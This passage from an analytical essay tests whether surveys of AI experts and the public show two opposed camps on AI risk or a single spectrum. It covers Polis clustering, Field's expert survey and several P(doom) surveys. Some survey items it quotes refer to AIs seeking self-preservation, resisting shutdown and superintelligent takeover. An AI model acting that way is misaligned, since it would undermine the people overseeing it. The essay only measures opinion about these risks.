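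3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the people on the map into k groups. It starts with k centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
4. Polis does this for several values of k, starting at two, and keeps the one with the highest silhouette coefficient.

The silhouette coefficient compares each person's average distance from their own group, a, with their average distance from the nearest other group, b. The person's value is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and Polis averages these values. With only one group, b doesn't exist, so a rule that picks the grouping with the highest silhouette can never return one group, however much the voters agree. The coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, can also be fairly high when there are no separate groups. Splitting one bell curve at its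 average gives about 0.55, and splitting a flat distribution gives about 0.63.

The nonprofit behind Polis, the Computational Democracy Project, describes its k-means method as very limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret. The project's *Opinion Group* adds that there is no single right way to detect opinion groups.

### Two groups of Americans

Dale, Narayanan and Megill, in *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, used a newer version, Polis 2.0, with more than 1,000 Americans recruited to resemble the population. Participants cast 87,317 votes, about 77 each, on roughly 150 statements from the organizers and 1,000 of their own. About 93 percent of the table of participants' votes on each statement was therefore empty. Polis put 773 people in one group and 273 in another. The larger group had more Democrats and independents, wanted many kinds of regulation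 and worried about what AI is already doing to people. The smaller group was more often Republican, more hopeful about AI and a bit more worried about government overreach.

A single spectrum from "regulate AI" to "leave it alone" could produce the same result. The groups' unequal sizes are not evidence of camps, because k-means would also split a single scale about 80 to 20 if most people were near one end and the numbers fell exponentially toward the other. The two groups also agreed on many points, including that social media should label AI-made posts and that AI needs regulation to prevent misuse.

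In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to let the public help choose rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 American adults took part, and they could vote on existing rules or add new ones (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Polis sorted them into two groups here too, although the groups agreed on most of the rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, present the exercise as a way to give the public a say in how language models behave. For that purpose, knowing which rules are popular in both groups is useful even if the line between the groups is arbitrary. But the participants were voting on how a chatbot should behave, so their votes are weak evidence about whether views on AI risk form two camps or a spectrum.

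A much smaller exercise shows that Polis may put someone in a group based on very little information. In March 2026, 62 people voted on 20 statements about AI in care, government and daily life, and Polis found three groups. According to *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, six of the people in these groups had voted only once, and two others had passed on every statement they saw. Sixteen of the 20 statements had the support of at least half of the voters in every group.

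### The methods side by side

| Method | Result if there are two camps | Result if there is a spectrum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip test | Significant dip | No significant dip | Whole-number scores create false peaks; small samples miss real ones |
| Bimodality coefficient | Above 0.555 | Below 0.555 | Skewed scores with one peak can pass; moderately separated camps can fail |
| Latent class, factor and mixture models compared by BIC | A model with two classes wins | A factor model with one class wins | Fitting only class models invents classes; BIC can miss camps that differ only in average worry |
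| MAXCOV | Covariance peaks where the camps mix | Roughly level covariance | Needs many people; skewed answers mislead the eye |
| MAMBAC | Difference peaks at the best cut | Flat or sagging line | The same |
| Comparison curve fit index | Above 0.55 | Below 0.45 | Tests for only one boundary at a time |
| Q methodology | Shared or opposed viewpoints | Can be the same | Ignores how strongly people hold their views |
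| k-means, including Polis | Two or more groups | Two or more groups | Choosing by silhouette rules out a single group |

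## Did the 2025 survey that reported two worldviews find two groups of people?

Severin Field's 2025 survey found that certain beliefs about AI go together, not that the people who hold them form separate groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* concludes that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints", but its clusters are made of statements. The paper does not cluster respondents or test whether the distribution of their views has two peaks. Its figures rule out a profession divided between two extremes, but they are compatible with both a spectrum and two moderate camps.

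### Nine statements and 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the ERA fellowship, an AI safety program in Cambridge, England. The fellowship also paid for the survey.

Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers, then turned the nine leading objections into the survey's statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give the average answer in each profession.

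| Statement | Agree | Average | Standard deviation | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 3.34 | 1.17 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 1.18 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
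| 4. AIs of the future will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 3.06 | 1.07 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. If AIs behave badly, we can always turn them off | 35% | 2.76 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.39 | 1.03 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
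| 8. Work on safety often wastes time and slows progress | 17% | 2.17 | 1.18 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

None of the nine statements covers misuse, regulation or the power of AI companies. Some respondents raised these subjects when Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One was more afraid of companies using AI unethically than of an evil AI. Another feared slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. The survey could hardly have found a third worldview built around such views because the nine statements did not measure them.

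### Two bundles of beliefs

Field calls the first worldview "AI as a controllable tool". It combines statements 4, 5 and 6 with a wish to build AGI soon. The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines statements 7 and 9 with more caution about building it.

The evidence is a diagram that joins two beliefs with a line if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25. Field included only the five statements with the strongest correlations, along with a question about when to build AGI. The four omitted statements include the one about AI welfare, which barely correlates with the rest. So even if the other beliefs share a factor, that factor doesn't cover everything Field asked about.

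The two bundles are also worded in opposite directions. Statements 4, 5 and 6 are reassuring, while 7 and 9 are alarming. As the reversed statements about licenses and superintelligence showed earlier, a single factor produces two such bundles even when people form a smooth spectrum. Field's rule for drawing lines may make the split look sharper. Read literally, the rule keeps only positive correlations, so it would leave out a strong negative correlation between "risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned". That negative correlation is what one would expect if both statements measured the same worry.

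A correlation of 0.25 is also rather weak. If it came only from two equal, strict camps that differed equally on both statements, their average answers would be just one standard deviation apart. On statement 5 that is 1.2 points, for instance 2.5 in one camp and 3.7 in the other. Adding up five such statements would separate the camps better, but there would still be only about a sixth fewer people in the middle than at the peaks. Stronger correlations would allow a larger dip in the middle, but they would not show that one exists.

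### What the averages can and cannot rule out

The nine standard deviations range from 1.03 to 1.32, so the experts were not totally polarized on any of the statements. A statement's standard deviation would have been 2 if half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if they had been spread evenly across the five answers.

Milder camps are not. For each statement, Field gives the share who agreed, the average and the standard deviation, and very different sets of answers can match all three. Here are two for statement 5, on whether people overstate catastrophic risks:

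| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 11% | 20% | 26% | 31% | 12% |
| Two peaks | 3% | 40% | 14% | 27% | 16% |

Both distributions have 43 percent agreement, an average of 3.13 and a standard deviation of 1.19. In the first, the number of people falls steadily on either side of "agree". In the second, few people are neutral and many agree or disagree.

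For statement 6, on turning AIs off, no set of answers with only one peak fits the published figures exactly. But the dip between peaks could be as small as four people in a hundred, which might easily be chance. A dip in the answers to one statement also wouldn't be enough to show camps, because members of a camp have to give similar answers to many statements.

The table contains one solid piece of evidence against a clean division. Forty-three percent of the experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks (statement 5), and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them (statement 9). If the same people answered both, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are consistent, but the first belongs to the "tool" worldview and the second to the "agent" worldview.

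The individual answers would show how many other respondents mixed the two worldviews, but neither those answers nor a reanalysis of them seems to be public. Field mentions a GitHub page with more correlation plots but doesn't give its address.

### Seven safety researchers

The safety researchers differ most from the rest of the sample, but there were almost certainly only seven of them, since their averages are all multiples of 1/7 (1.86 is 13/7, for example). Most of them came through the ERA fellowship.

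These seven averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with about 3.3 for academics and industry together. Their seven answers to the statement that we can always turn AIs off add up to only 9, so none of them agreed with it.

A small group this distinctive raises the correlations between statements. The shares Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, including seven safety researchers. By the covariance formula for two groups, the gap between those seven and everyone else adds about 0.13 to the correlation between statements 5 and 6, half of what is needed for a line in Field's diagram. It adds only about 0.05 for statements 4 and 6. The fellowship therefore can't have created the whole pattern, but it may have lifted some correlations over the threshold for a line.

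If half the sample had come from the fellowship, the same gap would have produced a correlation of about 0.34 between statements 5 and 6, even if the two were unrelated within each group. The diagram would show a link that depended entirely on whom Field had invited. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and so reports the professions separately. This helps with the averages, but the correlations are still calculated across the whole sample.

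*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University, and it shows how far an audience can differ from the profession. Before the event, their average estimate of existential risk from AI was 50.5 percent. The 25 attendees from academia did not differ significantly from the other 64, which suggests that choosing to attend mattered more than occupation. A researcher who added such an audience to a list of conference authors could easily get two peaks in the risk estimates.

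### The case for two worldviews

Field has better evidence that the beliefs form a pattern. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. That is a big difference on a five-point scale, but it compares people near opposite ends of a four-option question.

Beliefs also varied with knowledge of the safety literature. Field asked about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew a fair amount about it, 15 percent (about 4 of 26) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. The fellowship alone doesn't explain this gap, because without the seven safety researchers the figure would still be only 4 of 19, or 21 percent.

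The link was weaker for instrumental convergence, the idea that an intelligent agent will seek things like self-preservation whatever its main goal is. Familiarity with the term had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Although 63 percent of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, 51 percent agreed with statement 7, which expresses much the same idea in ordinary words, so people can evidently reach this conclusion without knowing the literature.

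Field also tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern about AI rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance. Field takes the lack of a clear change as support for the idea that people hold coherent and distinct worldviews.

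It is fair evidence that views are stable, but people in the middle of a spectrum can be as stubborn as members of a camp. Only 87 respondents continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Longer exposure may change views more. At the Harvard event, attendees' average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, though they had chosen to come.

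### Four thousand researchers

A much larger survey gives a different impression of the profession. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited a random selection of people who had posted AI papers online to take part. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses from more than 90 countries. Only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

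Someone who puts P(doom) at 10 percent may still worry most about misinformation, so the 3 percent doesn't measure the size of a worried camp. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, notes that more people worried about the control or alignment of future AI. At most 12 percent of people gave answers that fell under existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety or disempowerment. The total may be lower because one answer could count under several headings.

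Since each person named a single worry, their answers can't show which worries go together. The survey's agreement statements are more useful here. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent did neither. If opinion on this question were split into two camps with almost no one between them, we would expect far fewer neutral answers.

People who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1 percent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In Field's survey, by contrast, people who wanted rapid development tended to believe the risks are overstated. Both results can be true if the people who expect AGI include many enthusiasts and a few who are very afraid, but in that case expecting AGI doesn't show which side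 someone is on.

More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to talk, and 20 of these counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. However, ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts or recommendations, and a difference between the two groups doesn't show that nobody holds a view in between. Twenty people gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release AI that can speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company or government intervention.

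### Sorting people by risks and benefits

At least one survey did group the respondents themselves. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) asked roughly 2,200 US-based scientists who had published on AI how likely AI was to have five benefits, such as better health, and five harms, such as greater inequality. Bao left out one benefit and one harm and used latent class analysis on the other eight items, which sorted the scientists into five groups. The largest group, 41 percent of the scientists, expected both large benefits and large harms.

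The scientists' expectations of harm from AI explained less than 1 percent of the differences in their expectations of benefit. Two nearly independent dimensions would therefore describe their answers better than two opposed camps or a single spectrum from worried to enthusiastic. The harms in the survey didn't include extinction or loss of control, so the same may not hold for views on existential risk.

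The five groups themselves are less certain. Bao chose the number with the lowest BIC, the score that penalizes complicated models, but reports no comparison with a model in which people vary continuously. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a later analysis by Bao and two co-authors, apparently of the same survey, that also found five groups but with very different sizes:

| Group | Bao | Later analysis |
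|---|---|---|
| High risk, high benefit | 41% | 40.9% |
| Low risk, high benefit | 23% | 20.6% |
| High risk, low benefit | 21% | 9.5% |
| Medium risk and benefit | 9% | 28.8% |
| Low risk and benefit | 6% | 0.2% |

The middle group is three times as large in the later analysis. If both analyses used the same answers, whether the middle looked thinly or well populated depended on the method.

### Language researchers before ChatGPT

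The most direct statement about camps comes from an older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). In May and June 2022, they surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. They analyzed the answers of 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. ChatGPT came out a few months later, so the percentages are out of date, but the combinations of opinion are still useful.

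About 73 percent of respondents thought that AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 23 percent agreed with this and denied that AGI should be a priority for their field. The share who expected NLP to do more good than harm but also found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was also 23 percent. Sorting respondents into one camp that takes powerful AI seriously and another that doesn't would misplace many of them.

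Opinions were correlated. For example, 74 percent of people who thought AGI important believed that recent work was leading toward it, compared with 37 percent of the rest. The paper describes language-model optimists, who believe in making models bigger, and pessimists, who would rather learn from linguistics and other sciences. But its authors add that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps."

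Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, the method behind Polis's opinion maps. The strongest direction, belief in scale, accounted for only 11.7 percent of the variance, and the first eight together accounted for 41 percent. The second direction combined concern about AGI with concern about misuse and the carbon footprint of large models, although these worries are stereotypically associated with opposite camps.

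The small percentages exaggerate the point somewhat, because the analysis covered 101 variables, including gender and country, which reduce the share of variance that any single direction explains. The analysis also looked for patterns among variables and did not test whether people fell into separate groups. The correlations are better evidence. If two equal camps had been two standard deviations apart on every statement, measured by the spread within each camp, every pair of statements would have correlated at about 0.5. The strongest correlation between statements from different parts of the survey was 0.43, and most were much weaker. These correlations rule out two camps that far apart on every subject, but not camps on a single subject such as AGI.

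The survey also had no neutral option, because the authors wanted to push people to take a position. Someone near the middle had to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree", or decline to take a side. This is a reasonable way to find out which way people lean, but it makes it harder to tell whether anyone holds a middle view.

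## Do experts' probabilities of catastrophe gather at two values?

No published survey shows experts' P(doom) clustering at two values. In surveys that report enough detail to judge, most answers are low, with a long tail extending toward certainty and at most a slight sign of a second cluster. Some well-known figures come from studies whose design fixed the shape of the distribution in advance. The choice of scale can also add or remove a peak even when the answers stay the same.

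People often judge where others stand on AI risk by their P(doom) alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by eleven well-known people, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun (below 0.01 percent), Bengio (20 percent), Karnofsky (50 percent) and Yudkowsky (above 95 percent). None falls between 0.01 and 10 percent or between 50 and 80 percent. These gaps are weak evidence that experts' estimates cluster, because the names are not a random sample and extreme estimates are more quotable than moderate ones.

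### Fifty-nine leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, the organizers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The organizers didn't specify a cause, so the answers also cover dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war. Among the 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

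Half of the respondents gave answers between 14 and 50 percent, and the most common answers were in the twenties. Two equal camps, one at 10 percent and the other at 58, would have the same mean and standard deviation (24 points) as the actual answers, but nobody in that range. The organizers also saw a secondary cluster at 50 percent and above, and nine people answered 70 or more. Part of this cluster may be due to rounding, because 50 is a natural answer for anyone who feels unable to say.

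Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. So two people who expect the same future could give very different probabilities.

This survey could not have shown a gap between people who fear AI and people who dismiss the danger, because few of the latter go to a summit on existential risk. One critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

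### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts on AI since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three rounds, with 339 experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They attribute 51 percent of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and 49 percent to each person's own uncertainty. These figures cover all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, such as how much electricity AI will use, not just P(doom).

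We can calculate the same split for a yes-or-no event like doom. If people's probabilities average m, the total variance is m(1 − m), and the part due to disagreement is the variance of those probabilities. For the 59 safety leaders, disagreement accounts for 0.242² / (0.341 × 0.659), or 26 percent. Two equal camps that were certain of opposite outcomes would give 100 percent. Most of the uncertainty is therefore individual leaders' own doubt. But we can't tell from this percentage whether there are camps, because the two imaginary camps at 10 and 58 percent would also give 26 percent.

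The panel's other results show little sign of two extremes. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. In the spring of 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, 53 percent now thought an 8 was most likely, up from 38 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

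In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts answered a question closer to P(doom), about a catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts imply that this risk is five times as high if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. Two people could agree on the risk in each case and still give very different overall probabilities because one expects faster progress than the other.

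### Thousands of AI researchers

The largest surveys of P(doom) come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from the fall of 2023. Each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

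| Version | People | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet the median probability given for it was twice as high. Small differences in P(doom) between surveys therefore mean little.

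Nearly all the researchers also divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the worst outcome, 42 percent of them gave a probability below 5 percent, 20 percent gave at least 5 but less than 10, about 28 percent gave at least 10 but less than 25, and about 10 percent gave 25 or more. After adjusting for the width of the ranges, each one drew fewer researchers than the one below it. The answers therefore form a long tail, although ranges this wide could hide a narrow dip between two clusters.

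Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the first version and found that the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent, so at least one researcher in twenty answered zero. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and their answers did gather at one value, with a median of 10 percent and a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. Anyone who asks a chatbot for its P(doom) may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

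Grace (2023), who leads the surveys, charted researchers' 2016 and 2022 answers about extremely bad outcomes. The share who put the worst outcome at 50 percent or more rose from 3 to 9 percent between those years. The mean probability then fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, so the share giving such high probabilities has probably not kept growing.

The results of the 2024 survey apparently aren't out yet. AI Impacts promises them soon in its methods *FAQ*, as Grace did in July 2025 when replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Kauk's November 2026 paper still relies on the 2023 answers.

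Some skeptics may be missing from the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. If many others did the same, the true distribution has more people near zero than the survey shows. An excess of worried respondents seems to affect the median less, since AI Impacts found the same median of 5 percent among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman AI.

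### Forty-three answers, one by one

A smaller survey shows the shape in more detail. In May 2021, an employee of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been. The first gave the cause as too little technical safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. One respondent gave ranges instead of numbers. The other 43 answered as follows:

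| Probability | Too little research | AI not doing what people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6 | 4 |
| 10–19% | 14 | 10 |
| 20–29% | 10 | 3 |
| 30–39% | 1 | 6 |
| 40–49% | 1 | 2 |
| 50–59% | 2 | 6 |
| 60–69% | 3 | 3 |
| 70–79% | 1 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% or more | 3 | 5 |

On the first question, only two people answered between 30 and 49 percent, but this could easily be chance rather than a gap between two camps. The 13 people who answered 30 percent or more are spread thinly over the whole upper range, and an even spread would put nearly four of them between 30 and 49. On the second question, eight of the same people answered in that range.

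The second column also has a dip, in the forties, but it probably comes from rounding. Five of the six answers in the thirties were exactly 30, and five of the six in the fifties were exactly 50.

If the survey had gone only to MIRI and OpenAI, it would have found two clear camps. On the second question, the six people who gave their affiliation as OpenAI all answered 30 percent or less, and the five from MIRI all answered 66 percent or more. Eleven other respondents answered between those two figures.

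The comments also suggest that a single answer can reflect a mixture of views. One respondent who answered 50 percent could see some perspectives that implied less than 10 percent and others that implied much more, but had no settled way of combining them. The same person would have answered about 15 percent on a narrower reading of the question.

### How the scale makes peaks

Log-odds are an alternative to ordinary probabilities:

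log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 10 percent has −2.20, and 90 percent has 2.20. Evidence that triples the odds adds 1.10 to a person's log-odds, whether it moves them from 10 to 25 percent or from 50 to 75 percent.

Converting log-odds back to probabilities compresses the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent covers 2.3 units of log-odds, compared with 0.4 for moving from 50 to 60 percent. Estimates that are widely spread in log-odds therefore cluster near 0 and 100 percent.

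Suppose opinion follows a single bell curve in log-odds, centered on even odds, with standard deviation σ. The height of the probability curve at p is the height of the bell curve at the matching log-odds, x, divided by p(1 − p). Setting its slope to zero gives

x = σ²(2p − 1)

The middle, where x = 0 and p = ½, always satisfies this. Near the middle, 2p − 1 is about x/2, so the right-hand side grows σ²/2 times as fast as the left. If σ² is at most 2, the middle is the only solution, so it is the peak. If σ² is greater than 2 (σ above about 1.41), the middle becomes a valley with a peak on either side.

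The table gives the share of people in each range of probability for three bell curves. The ranges above 50 percent mirror those below.

| Probability | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 1.4% | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| 10–20% | 6.9% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| 20–30% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| 30–40% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 5.7% |
| 40–50% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 5.4% |

With σ = 2, the peaks are at about 2 and 98 percent, and the curve is almost twice as high at the peaks as at 50 percent. A chart of these probabilities would seem to show separate groups of optimists and doomers, even though everyone belongs to a single group.

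Experts' answers center below even odds, which makes a false second peak less likely. One appears only if σ exceeds about 2.0 when the median is 25 percent, or about 2.5 when it is 5 percent. The quartiles of a bell curve are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so the safety leaders' quartiles of 14 and 50 percent imply a σ of about 1.3. For the AI researchers, Grace and colleagues report quartiles 19 points apart, which are almost certainly 1 and 20 percent. Those imply a σ of about 2.4, just short of the roughly 2.5 needed for a second peak.

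A single bell curve in log-odds fits the researchers' answers well. With a median of 5 percent and a σ of 2.4, it predicts a mean of 16.0 percent, and the actual mean was 16.2. It also predicts that one person in twenty would answer above 72 percent, and Kauk's figure is 70. One group is enough to explain these figures, though a few summary numbers can't rule out a small second group. The individual answers are public, so anyone could run the dip test on them.

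The same method predicts that four to six of the 59 safety leaders would answer 70 percent or more, and nine did. The extra answers might come from a small camp that expects catastrophe, but with so few people they might also be due to chance.

A log-odds scale has no place for 0 or 100 percent, so those answers pile up wherever a chart puts them. Kauk's chart uses a logarithmic scale of probability, which has the same problem at zero, and it puts every answer of 0.1 percent or less at the bottom. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0 and 1 percent stand for tiny fractions of a percent, so the people in such a pile may disagree by factors of thousands.

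Round-number answers can distort the dip on either scale. If 12 percent of people answer exactly 10 percent and another 12 percent answer exactly 50, the dip is at least 0.06, because a curve with one peak can jump at only one of those values. With 200 respondents, a dip that large would count as significant evidence of two peaks. As with whole-number scores, spreading the answers out at random reduces the problem.

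The format of the question can matter even more. In one experiment, people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts points out that only one study has found this, but a survey that mixed the two formats could easily make it look as if there were two camps.

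Log-odds are better for finding out what people believe, because 0.1 and 10 percent are very different beliefs even though they look close together on an ordinary chart. Plain probabilities may be better for predicting what people will support, since someone weighing benefits against harms would treat 0.1 and 0.01 percent almost alike. A range that contains nobody stays empty on both scales, because changing the scale doesn't change the order of the answers, but a dip that appears on only one scale is weak evidence of camps.

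### Groups chosen because they disagreed

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity, whose participants included experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Kauk notes that the two groups' estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ran from below one in a million to 37 percent. That range covers more than 13 units of log-odds, but a chart with bars ten percentage points wide would show it in four bars. These figures don't show whether the estimates cluster anywhere within the range.

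Analysts also compared "concerned" and "skeptical" participants, but they formed these groups from the participants' own estimates, which creates a gap in any population. For example, the top and bottom thirds of a single bell curve average 2.2 standard deviations apart, and neither group includes anyone from the middle.

For its next project, in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, most of whom came recommended by Open Philanthropy staff or other effective altruists. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The organizers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups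 doesn't show how many experts hold views in between. This selection also makes any general factor look stronger.

The project helped to clarify the disagreement. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it. One of the project's best test questions was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could operate on its own and resist being switched off. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

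The two sides disagreed mostly about the longer term. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out when humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

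The gap nearly disappeared when the groups were asked whether AI would have severe effects within a thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. In log-odds, the groups were 0.4 units apart on this question, compared with 5.3 on existential catastrophe by 2100. So even among people picked for their disagreement, the split into two camps depended on the question.

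### Shares of a catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) seems better suited to finding different worldviews, but it can't measure a general level of worry because its respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. In August 2020, AI safety and governance researchers were asked how probable five scenarios and an "other" category were under that assumption, and 75 replied. The scenarios included a takeover by one superintelligent AI, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

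The question assumes a catastrophe, so the answers don't measure how likely respondents think one is. Someone who puts the probability at 1 percent could give the same answer as someone who puts it at 99 percent.

Six shares that add up to 100 percent can't all rise together. If they vary equally, the correlations between them must average −1/5, whatever the respondents believe, because their sum is fixed. A factor analysis might therefore show "people who fear war" opposed to "people who fear superintelligence" even if those who fear one more than average also tend to fear the other more.

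The answers rule out completely separate camps. The median for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent. If the researchers had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points. It was actually 9 to 18 points, depending on the scenario. Every scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one researcher, but the typical researcher divided the probability among several scenarios and had low confidence in the estimates.

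### Dip, tail or no verdict

| Survey | Shape of the answers |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016–2023 | Long tail, with most answers near zero |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Long, thin tail; the apparent dips involve only a few people |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Long tail, with a possible second bunch at 50 percent and above |
| Tournament, 2022 | Can't say: the published range is huge but doesn't show where people bunch |
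| Skeptics and concerned experts, 2023 | Wide gap, created by the choice of participants |
| Scenario survey, 2020 | Can't say: the question takes catastrophe for granted |
| Expert panel, 2025–2026 | Can't say: the split of variation covers many questions and doesn't show where people bunch |

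## Why do answers to different questions about AI risk go together?

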